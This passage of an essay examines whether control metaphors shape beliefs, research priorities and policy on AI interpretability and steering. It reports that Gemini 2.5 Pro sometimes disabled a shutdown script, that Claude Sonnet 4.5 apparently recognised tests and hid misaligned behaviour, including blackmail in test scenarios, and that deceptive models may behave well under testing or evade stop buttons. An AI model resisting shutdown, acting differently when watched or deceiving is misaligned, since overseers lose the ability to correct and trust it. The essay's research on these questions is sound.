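|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76 | 68 |
| Dial | 84 | 71 |

Explaining the limits reduces how much the dial raises the average estimate from 8 points to 3. When nobody mentions the limits, readers of the plain text still overestimate by 9 points, so the metaphor would account for slightly less than half of the dial group's 17-point error. Without a plain-text group, researchers would wrongly attribute the whole error to the dial.

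Effects of this size call for a large sample. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25, then detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability requires about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392

people in each. Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to the 80% probability. Testing whether the account of limits shrinks the effect of the dial by 5 points takes twice as many, about 784 per group, because it compares two differences and each one is uncertain. Six groups would need about 4,700 people. That is fewer than FrameWorks surveyed, but far more than the 253 in the one-word crime experiment.

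A second set of questions would test whether beliefs about controlling one trait extend to AI safety more broadly. After reading only about candour, participants could say how confident they are that developers can stop a model from deceiving its users, whom they would blame if it did, and whether companies should have to let outsiders test their models. They could also divide a research budget between interpretability and other safety work. If a metaphor changed people's estimates for one vector but none of these answers, it would matter less for policy than its critics suppose. Repeating some of the questions a week later would show whether people still remember the limits as well as the dial.

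Sliders need a separate test that holds the evidence constant. One group would steer a model with a slider, a second would type the same setting as a number, and a third would watch a recording of someone else's session. Each person in the second and third groups would see the same outputs as a partner in the slider group, and all three groups would then make predictions about the same new questions. Because the outputs match, any extra confidence in the slider group would have to come from moving the slider or from its appearance.

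A fourth group could use a slider that isn't connected to the model, while the text varies at random. If these participants still felt in control, that would show that a slider alone can create a belief in control. The researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the slider did nothing.

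## Research priorities: what the field's records show

Control metaphors could change what scientists study or what funders pay for. They might draw people into interpretability from other safety work, or lead people already in the field to spend more time steering models and less time reading them. The evidence is mostly essays in which researchers argue about priorities and explain their own choices, along with the results they cite.

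### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have a theory of how talk about the future shapes research. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied a research project at the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements, roughly as follows:

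1. Advocates describe what a technology might do, often vaguely.
2. Funders or managers respond with money, staff and some protection from demands for immediate results.
3. In return, the researchers have to pursue more specific goals derived from the promise.
4. Their results lead to revised promises, and the cycle starts again.

After several rounds, the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink, though it doesn't always.

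Through this process, a control metaphor could influence even researchers who don't take it literally. Suppose an advocate promises a dial for deception and a foundation funds one. The grant might require the research team to deliver, within two years, a vector that lowers the model's score on a deception test. A team member who would rather find out why the model deceives would then have a reason to work on the vector first.

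Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises matter most before a technology has shown its practical value, when its backers still have to sustain investment. Interpretability is at this stage as a safety tool, since its advocates mainly hope to use it on models more dangerous than today's. Brown also wrote an editorial on research into expectations with Borup, Van Lente and a fourth author, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006).

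But the theory is about promises, and people can make promises without metaphors. "We will be able to reduce deception" commits a team to much the same thing as "we will build a deception dial". Evidence that promises attracted money to interpretability would therefore not show that metaphors did. A metaphor would have attracted money only if it made the promise larger or persuaded someone the plain wording would not have.

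### Amodei's case for interpretability

Amodei made the best-known call for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He argued that many of the risks of AI arise because developers can't see why a model does what it does. They can't rule out a tendency to deceive, because a deceptive model may behave well when they test it. They can find ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error. Some lenders can't use AI for mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions.

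In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work. He asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, encouraged academics and neuroscientists to join the field, and suggested that governments require companies to disclose how they use it in safety testing. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to gain time for the research.

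The essay's main image is a medical scan. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He compares its use to the way a doctor takes an MRI, prescribes a drug and takes another MRI to see whether the treatment is working. Interpretability provides the scans, while the drug is mostly other training methods.

In a footnote, Amodei warns against using interpretability as both a gauge and a control. He says it should work like a hidden exam for a model's alignment, and that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the exam measures, because the model might learn to pass without becoming any safer.

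Amodei devotes one paragraph of his long argument about diagnosis to control. He says that researchers can raise or lower a feature's importance, "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain", and gives Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable example. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that images of knobs and dials won support for interpretability has to explain why control takes up so little of it.

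Amodei's essay fits van Lente's theory better than it fits a theory about control metaphors. Amodei asked for resources on the strength of a dated promise: Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was less certain about when a true "MRI for AI" would exist, and would bet strongly only on its arriving within 5 to 10 years. He also expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how companies approve their most capable models. If they do, researchers will have to diagnose models reliably, and a better way to adjust a model's behavior won't meet that requirement.

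### The case against

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. This field tries to trace behaviour to particular neurons and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together perform a task. Hendrycks and Hiscott reviewed more than a decade of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed.

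One interpretability method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the highlighted areas barely changed when they replaced the parameters in some of the model's layers with random numbers, so the highlighting revealed little about what the model had learned. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

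Hendrycks and Hiscott also gave a reason to expect such failures. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. This is a persuasive argument that a few sentences can't completely explain a model, but it doesn't rule out a useful explanation of one behaviour.

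The essay attributes some of the field's appeal to a hope of control. It summarises the reasoning as "to know is to control", and suggests that the word "mechanistic" makes people think of clockwork that they can take apart and understand. This is a claim about how a metaphor affects researchers, although the metaphor is clockwork rather than a control such as a knob. The essay offers no evidence that the word attracted anyone, and it gives other explanations, including the tastes of mathematically minded researchers and the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

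Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation also complicates the idea that control language benefits interpretability as a whole, because they used the promise of control to argue for putting less effort into explaining models in detail. They wanted to move that effort to representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and can "identify, amplify, and suppress" characteristics of a model. Hendrycks had helped develop the method, so they were also arguing for his own work. They thought developers could make models safer by changing these patterns without first understanding the mechanism.

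*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that the field is reductionist, since mechanisms exist at many levels and an explanation in terms of large parts can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons. But it gives an example of a metaphor that may be misdirecting research. Researchers sometimes say they want to carve a network at its joints, a phrase that goes back to Plato and suggests there is one correct way to divide it.

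Depending on researchers' choices, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this as a fault to repair. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct set of features, and that a division useful for controlling outputs might differ from one useful for detecting deception. If they are right, the search for one true set has wasted researchers' time. Their example involves a metaphor of anatomy rather than control, but it comes closer than any of the essays about priorities to showing how a metaphor could change scientific work, because it identifies an observation that the metaphor makes look like a problem.

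### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the team was giving them lower priority. They had tested whether the autoencoders' features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

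They compared the features with a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors available. A probe learns a list of numbers w from labelled examples and flags a request when

w · h > c,

where h is the activation and c a threshold. A detector built from a sparse autoencoder works in the same way but reads the autoencoder's features instead of the activation. The researchers expected a detector that used only a few meaningful features to cope better with new tricks, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

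| Detector | Examples like those in training | New tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Worked well | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. The features did help the team discover accidental differences between its sets of harmful and harmless requests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do that too, although this isn't a fully independent check, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both that paper and the DeepMind study.

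Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have changed the team's direction. They also considered other groups' disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering, including AxBench, and speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in sparse autoencoders. Later evidence supports their doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known, though the designs explained about 71% of the data's variation.

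DeepMind became less interested in sparse autoencoders even though they had been described as tools for control. Anthropic had used them to create Golden Gate Claude, and Goodfire had presented sparse autoencoder features as sliders for developers only four months before Smith and colleagues published their results. The main experiment behind DeepMind's change tested using sparse autoencoders to read a model's internal states, not to steer the model.

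In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced the broader change it called pragmatic interpretability. The team advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only when those fail. This advice raises the standing of steering because steering takes little effort and sometimes works, not because it resembles turning a knob. The same advice can also favour solving a problem without steering. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's reasoning and guessed that the model was confused about which instruction took precedence. A clearer prompt made it comply every time, so the team stopped there.

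The announcement's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When five researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. DeepMind's researchers say that a year earlier they would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make such steering easier.

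DeepMind classifies this work as using a model's internals for control instead of understanding. But the auditors steered the model to measure it, and the 8% figure depends on what the steering vector did. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to choose blackmail in a test scenario, so the auditors could not identify the right vector just by checking whether the model stopped mentioning tests. A vector might also have added misaligned tendencies. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

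### Replies to the pragmatic approach

Some researchers still want to reverse-engineer models completely. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if its developers know why it works. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Gao uses this image of control to argue for understanding, much as McGrath used a badly connected steering wheel to describe what current training lacks.

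Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work has produced little. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. His group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained new, simpler models to do this, so the comparison doesn't show that the circuits in existing large models are equally simple. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that researchers will be able to extend the method. He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures his field can devise.

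The two camps disagree about what counts as progress. DeepMind wants researchers to show that an insight helps with a task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. A critic commenting on its announcement replied that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world. Another commenter, responding to Gao's essay, objected that no person could ever hold a full explanation of a model in mind, and that an approximate one would be hard to distinguish from what the pragmatists already seek. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that each camp is right about something important but has missed something.

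Requiring research to improve a measured result could favour steering even if nobody used a control metaphor. Researchers can score a model before and after steering within hours, while a better explanation may take years to prove useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that measuring intervention will crowd out measuring understanding, because work survives only if it beats simpler methods. *Automated interpretability driven model auditing and control* goes further than DeepMind by proposing intervention outcomes as the ground truth for interpretability. Under that standard, an explanation succeeds if experts can use it to find a model's errors and automated tools can then edit the model to fix them.

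This is the kind of requirement van Lente described, and it would direct effort towards changing models. But the agenda's justification for it is that explanations should help people act, and researchers could adopt that aim without picturing a dial.

### Reading models in safety audits

Some of the most useful recent work reads models without trying to change them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It works in four steps:

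1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A language model called the verbalizer writes a description of the activation.
3. A second language model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. The researchers score how similar the rebuilt activation is to the original and use the score to train both models.

The descriptions are uninformative at first but improve with training. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for things the model had computed but not included in its output, such as a belief that someone was testing it. The researchers used independent methods to check their findings.

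*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) also reports a more systematic test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Investigators in an earlier exercise of this kind did have the training data, and DeepMind's researchers had complained that some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious documents.

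A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer produced "this text is about trains" whenever the model's activation encoded suspicion of a test, and the reconstructor was trained to rebuild the right activation from that sentence. The score would be excellent even though the description was false. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related worry, that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts the auditors are looking for. Sparse autoencoders have recovered a low share of true features, which is a warning that a method can rebuild data well without describing it correctly. The independent checks and the test on a model with a known fault are therefore better evidence than the score.

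These audits don't fit the idea that control language has pulled the field towards steering. Anthropic used the language of a dial to describe Golden Gate Claude in 2024, but two years later it presented its new method as a way to find out what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". The reconstructor could in principle also help with steering, since it turns sentences into activations, but the auditors valued the tool for what it revealed.

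### Figures on research effort

Counts of researchers or papers could show whether the balance between reading models and changing them has shifted, but only if they separate the two, which the usual categories don't. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a directory that estimates how many people work on each approach, groups steering and probing under "pragmatic interpretability" and says that both can lead quickly to "monitoring and control tools". That category could grow entirely through work on probes, which only read. The review's list of associated names also isn't a staff list, since it includes Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

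The survey by Barez and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the field is devoted to steering. Passages under headings about steering take up about 4 of its roughly 120 pages of main text, compared with about 22 for methods of extracting features. The survey distinguishes six approaches to research, and only the pragmatic one is defined by its interventions. The others focus on complete understanding, how models learn, the causes of their behaviour over time, models' explanations of themselves, and automation. Page counts reflect the interests of a survey's authors rather than how many people work on each topic, and features are used both to read models and to steer them. Even so, the field would probably look different if it had reorganised itself around steering.

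Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing fast, but that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. This is one researcher's impression, and funders may be more enthusiastic than colleagues.

### Rival explanations

Published results are the best-supported explanation for the move away from sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team made a prediction, tested it, got the opposite result and changed its plans within months. The researchers' account of their own motives could be incomplete, but it matches the order of events.

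The earlier enthusiasm for the method is harder to explain, but an expectation of control may have contributed. Smith and colleagues recall a hope that with a little extra work autoencoders would make models "super interpretable and easy to play with", and researchers expected cleaner directions for steering. Still, the main attraction they describe was a complete list of the concepts inside a model. Their account also doesn't show whether words like "slider" created the hope of control or merely expressed it.

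Steering is popular partly because it takes little computing power. A student can compute a vector from a few pairs of prompts on a small open model, while training a large set of autoencoders takes far more computing. Amodei recommended interpretability to academics partly because much of it needs little computing, and DeepMind makes the same point about simple methods. In biology, Sturtevant's question about genes could also be studied with few resources.

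The effect of a striking demonstration is hard to separate from the effect of the words used to describe it. Golden Gate Claude showed thousands of people a model that kept returning to one subject, and it might have attracted the same interest if Anthropic had described it only in mathematical terms. The Sonnet audit is a useful comparison because it interests researchers mostly for two numbers, 0% and 8%.

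Companies also have commercial reasons to invest. Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage, especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions. OpenAI reportedly became interested in buying Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain security breaches, although Goodfire itself promises "intentionally designed systems". DeepMind's researchers deny that they changed direction to prove their worth to Google. They have an interest in saying so, but people outside AI companies had recommended the same approach.

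Researchers' tastes probably work against steering. DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, prefer elaborate and intellectually satisfying methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about people who like neat explanations. Adding one vector to an activation is simple, so steering would get less attention than it does if taste alone decided priorities.

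To show that wording has an effect of its own, researchers would need to find patterns that the other explanations don't predict.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Wording | Effort grows after a change of terms, although methods, costs and results stay the same |
| Results | Effort follows successes and failures, whatever people call the method |
| Cost | Effort grows when someone releases free tools or open models |
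| Demonstrations | Effort grows after a public demonstration, even a plainly worded one |
| Commercial demand | Companies with paying customers move before universities do |
| Taste | Researchers keep an elegant method after a simpler one has beaten it |

A funder could test the effect of wording with an experiment instead of waiting for a clear case in the historical record. It could send each reviewer a set of real proposals that included the same steering project, with its description randomly assigned to use either control words or plain language. If reviewers ranked the project higher when it was described in control words, the wording would be responsible. Including proposals for monitoring would show which research ranked lower as a result. The experiment would only measure the effect on reviewers' scores, so the funder would still have to check whether those scores decided who got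 the money.

Past changes in funders' language could also help. Suppose, with invented figures, that one foundation starts calling steering a "dial" in its calls for proposals while a similar foundation keeps its old wording. Over the next year, the share of proposals about steering rises from 10% to 18% at the first and from 9% to 14% at the second. The estimated effect of the new wording is

(18 − 10) − (14 − 9) = 3 percentage points.

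The 5-point rise at the second foundation represents the effect of everything that influenced both foundations, such as a new demonstration or a cheaper method. The estimate is wrong if the first foundation changed its wording because it had already decided to fund more steering, so researchers would also need its internal drafts and minutes to check.

Following individual promises over time would test van Lente's part of the argument. In *The rise and fall of promises*, Gaillard and Hachana (2025) point out that few methods exist for doing this and propose one for nanoscience, a field that has suffered from overpromising. For interpretability, researchers could record what each paper or grant promised, in what words and by when, and then check whether anyone delivered it. Anthropic's goal for 2027 would be easy to include because it has a date. If funders tolerated missed promises worded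 in terms of control for longer than equally large ones in plain language, the metaphor would be a plausible reason.

Critics could also look for neglected research, as Keller did with fruit flies. The obvious candidate is research on steering's side effects, which might seem unnecessary if steering is pictured as a well-made dial. But Anthropic published a study of side effects five months after Golden Gate Claude, while the geneticists Keller studied waited about two decades after the main technical obstacles had gone. Detailed tests of steering in the largest models are still uncommon, but outside researchers can't get the weights they would need to run them, which is a simpler explanation than the metaphor.

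## Policy documents and studies of legislators: what they show about belief in control

Governments fund AI research and regulate AI companies. Critics of control metaphors worry that officials will hear talk of dials and switches, conclude that developers can adjust a model's traits at will, and rely on controls that don't work. This worry combines three claims: that officials use control language, that they believe developers have this much control, and that the language caused the belief. Policy documents can establish the first claim. To establish the second, researchers would have to ask officials what they believe, or find decisions that make sense only if officials hold that belief. To establish the third, they would have to compare officials who received the same facts in different words.

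### What the US government asks for

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and AGORA archived the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). One short section groups interpretability with control and with robustness against deliberate attacks. It describes the inner workings of advanced models as "poorly understood" and says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. According to the plan, this makes models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The administration therefore called for a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

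This passage contains no image like a knob or a dial. Its most questionable assumption is that better explanations will make models more predictable. Understanding how something works doesn't always make it possible to predict. Meteorologists, for example, understand how storms form but can't forecast one months ahead. An official could therefore expect too much of interpretability without having heard a control metaphor.

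In June 2026 the resulting programme issued *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers that lists fifteen research challenges. DARPA prepared it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. They drew on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

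The five challenges on interpretability are almost entirely about understanding AI systems. DARPA wants operators to be able to "predict, explain, and audit" what a model does and trace why an AI agent took a particular series of actions. One of the five is to find the causes of a failure without any access to the model's internals.

DARPA lists five challenges for control, beginning with "verifiable steerability". It wants models that recognise the limits of their competence, stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and behave predictably when the task or the operator's intent changes. The phrase suggests a vehicle with a certified steering wheel, but a steering wheel doesn't ask its driver for guidance. Researchers might develop such models through further training, through representation engineering, or by building in measures of uncertainty.

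Activation steering appears in a later challenge about correcting an agent while it is working. DARPA lists it as one potential intervention, alongside overriding the agent's instructions and taking away its tools. The intervention would have to work quickly and reliably from partial information, and "without degrading mission performance". It would therefore need to have little effect on anything else, but steering often had wider effects in Anthropic's tests.

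DARPA writes that current control mechanisms don't scale effectively as models become more complex and their uses more varied, and it doesn't suggest that anyone can meet these requirements yet. In another challenge, it asks for sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can do, and tells researchers to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. DARPA would have less need for such a sandbox if it expected to turn down an agent's bad intentions with a dial.

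DARPA sounds more confident in the guide's closing appeal, where it describes AI control as developing ways of "actively steering their behavior with precision". People who read only this part will miss most of the warnings, as with the abstracts of some research papers. But DARPA's sentence describes what the programme is meant to produce.

In the guide, DARPA also warns about misplaced confidence, though in explanations rather than controls. It notes that if researchers simply automate the writing of explanations, the results may be fluent but false and create "a dangerous sense of over-trust". DARPA was therefore aware of a risk very similar to the one critics of control metaphors describe.

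### What advocates tell policymakers

Officials also get ideas from organisations that write for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is a policy memo by a fellow in a programme on AI safety policy. The fellow borrows Amodei's image of an MRI scan, then switches to surgical metaphors. The fellow describes editing particular facts in a model as a "surgical tool" with "side effects", and describes making a model forget dangerous or secret information the same way. The fellow suggests that interpretability could help developers "incise and excise" with fewer side effects.

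The surgery metaphor can suggest either risk or precision. Patients know that an operation carries risks and may be impossible to undo, so "surgical tool" arguably implies less control than "dial". But people also use "surgical" to mean extremely precise, as Anthropic did when it introduced Golden Gate Claude. The memo's passage on editing facts contains both meanings. It begins with the hope that interpretability could allow edits "without risking a reduction in performance" and ends with the weaker hope of fewer side effects.

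The memo's recommendations concern understanding more than control. They include more federal funding, joint research with companies on weaknesses that security tests reveal, and a preference for interpretable systems when agencies buy AI for high-stakes work. Under the last proposal, an agency would count poor understanding of a system against buying it. Officials could misapply this preference if they assumed that the best-understood system was also the easiest to control. The comparison of 90 sparse autoencoders gives no reason to expect that. The fellow concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and that standard measures may be premature.

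*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with a stronger promise, suggesting that people could control the most powerful models "with clarity and precision" if they could genuinely understand the models' "thoughts". Most of the guide then explains why full understanding is unlikely. It describes attempts to trace exact mechanisms as precise but impractical, and methods that work with broader patterns, including steering, as practical but imprecise.

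The guide presents Golden Gate Claude as an outlier. Its more typical example is a feature labelled as responding to words that begin with S, which often failed to respond to "short". The guide also warns that suppressing toxicity might suppress justified confrontation, and calls such interventions "blunt rather than surgical". A policymaker who reads the whole guide therefore sees surgical precision mainly as a standard that steering fails to meet.

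The guide now looks too pessimistic in one respect. It states that adding a vague vector for success at mathematics does very little for a model's mathematical reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra's edit has since improved a small model's math results. That edit worked by reducing repetition, which is a much more specific target than "success at math".

### International assessments

The most widely endorsed scientific assessments are more sceptical than either advocacy text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for governments, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its table of 17 technical safeguards puts interpretability in the same row as mathematical verification and describes current methods as "rarely competitive" in practice. Another row covers monitors that look for deception in a model's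 internal computations. These can be efficient, but they lack robustness and reliability. Activation steering has no row of its own. The report also notes significant debate among experts about how promising interpretability is.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reached a similar view in July, after a meeting that included governments, AI companies and academics. They write that interpretability might help researchers change a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice, but consider it unclear how much practical value the newer techniques add to simpler ones. They discuss interpretability in their chapter on building systems and verifying that they work, while their chapter on control is mostly about monitoring, oversight and outside restrictions.

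The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists safeguards that survive retraining among the useful results of working with a model's representations. The Singapore text is also less optimistic here. It says the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker.

An official who relied on either assessment would have little reason to expect a working deception dial. But both documents are long, and the cautious remarks on interpretability take up only a few lines in each, so officials who read only a colleague's summary may never see them.

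Policy documents also use "interpretability" in more than one sense. The Singapore text's companion report on AI agents explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "explainability" for an account of a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of those decisions. A company might satisfy these demands without examining a neural network's internals, so counting the word "interpretability" in laws would greatly exaggerate official interest in features and steering.

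### Stopping a system and switching off a trait

The word "switch" is even easier to misread, because in AI policy it usually refers to shutting down a whole system. The companion report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues gives three examples. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A Chinese framework for AI safety calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. Guidance from Singapore recommends kill switches that an agent can't tamper with because they run separately from it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

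Shutting down a system and removing one trait from it are very different tasks.

| | Stop button for a system | Switch for one trait |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | The system stops acting | The system keeps working without the trait |
| Knowledge required | How the system runs and what it can access | Which intervention changes the trait, and what else it changes |
| Way to check it | See whether the system is still acting | Test for the trait in many different situations |
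| Typical failure | The agent evades the button, or a copy keeps running | The trait remains in untested situations, or other behaviour changes |

Engineers can build a stop button without knowing anything about a model's features, because they can cut off its power, its computing resources or its access to other systems. An official may demand one as a last resort, believing that developers have very little control over a model's goals. Shutdown requirements therefore provide almost no evidence about whether officials believe in honesty dials. If anything, they suggest that officials doubt finer controls will always work.

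Even shutting down an agent is less simple than turning off a light, because stopping it doesn't reverse changes it has already made, such as deleting files or sending payments. Turning off a steering vector wouldn't reverse them either. The companion report therefore defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which would group an agent's actions so that people could reverse them together.

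Some companies have replaced the single switch with a series of steps. IBM's "containment ladder", for example, first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. This control is graded, like a dial, but each step restricts something that engineers can name and check. They can confirm from a log that an agent no longer has access to a database, but they have no equivalent record of whether it still tends to deceive.

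DARPA's challenge on correcting agents lists activation steering next to withdrawing tools, which mixes the two kinds of control. Listing them together may be sensible engineering, because an operator would want both, but a reader could easily assume they are equally dependable.

### An experiment on state legislators

Many people contribute to a policy document, and its wording may reflect compromise or habit. An experiment can show more directly how officials respond to a message. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe one on AI policy in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random, and each message combined one of three types of content with one of two themes.

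| Content | Economic and international competition | Social and ethical effects |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Message 1 | Message 2 |
| Expert information | Message 3 | Message 4 |
| Background on the think tank | Message 5 | Message 6 |

Schiff and Schiff describe the messages in an article for a London School of Economics blog. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The expert messages came with fact sheets, while the background messages, the control condition, linked to the think tank's website. All the emails went out in late 2021 and invited legislators to a webinar that December.

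The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers interpret as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the offices that received background messages had engaged (an invented figure), 12.8% of those that received expert information and 13.4% of those that received stories would have engaged. The economic and ethical themes worked equally well.

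The study is strong evidence about attention, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and measured what real offices did. It also counts against the idea that officials respond only to technical facts on a technical subject. But a click doesn't show that a legislator believes the story. Someone may open a story because they doubt it, and in many offices the person who clicks is probably an assistant.

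Stories also differ from metaphors. The account of Williams's arrest contains facts that the background message lacks, so its effect could have come from those facts, the story form, or both. To test a control metaphor on legislators, a study would need to change a single word, as the crime experiments did, and measure what the recipients believed.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more with both stories and expert information. If a metaphor has most influence on people who know little about its subject, these offices would be a good place to look for an effect. But the people there who are most curious about AI may also read enough to learn its limits.

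### What legislators said about AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) gives some direct evidence about beliefs, from a survey that followed the experiment. In late 2021 and early 2022, 129 state legislative offices in 44 states responded. Fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

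In one question that comes close to the issue of control, legislators chose between two views of AI. The first was that its benefits are tremendous and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address". The second was that the risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Of those who answered, 73% chose the second view, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. In another question, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait.

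These answers don't suggest that most of the legislators were complacent. But each option combines several ideas, so the result doesn't measure belief in control. Someone could choose the first view because they trust the law rather than developers to deal with the risks. Someone else could choose the second because they think companies have good controls but don't bother to use them. Legislators who are concerned about a risk may have either high or low confidence in the tools for reducing it.

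The survey is also old for this purpose. It took place before ChatGPT, and more than two years before Golden Gate Claude. A new survey should separate the ideas that the old question combined, by asking officials:

- how reliably developers can now reduce one named trait, such as deception, in situations they haven't tested
- how reliably they will be able to do so in five years
- whether reducing one trait tends to change others
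- how they would check a company's claim that it had succeeded.

A low response rate would make it hard to add an experiment on wording. Suppose 129 officials again took part, half of them read the word "dial", and all of them estimated how often a steering vector would work on a scale from 0 to 100. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25, the smallest difference the researchers could detect with 80% probability would be about

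2.8 × 25 × √(2/64.5) ≈ 12 points.

An effect of 5 points could still matter but would usually go undetected. Researchers could get larger samples by including legislative staff and civil servants, who often do more of the technical reading than legislators do.

### Maas's account of how metaphors enter law

In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas argues that metaphors influence the whole process by which societies respond to a technology, from the first research to court decisions. He divides this process into five stages and gives historical cases for each, though the cases vary in how well they isolate the metaphor's effect.

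| Stage | One of Maas's cases | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
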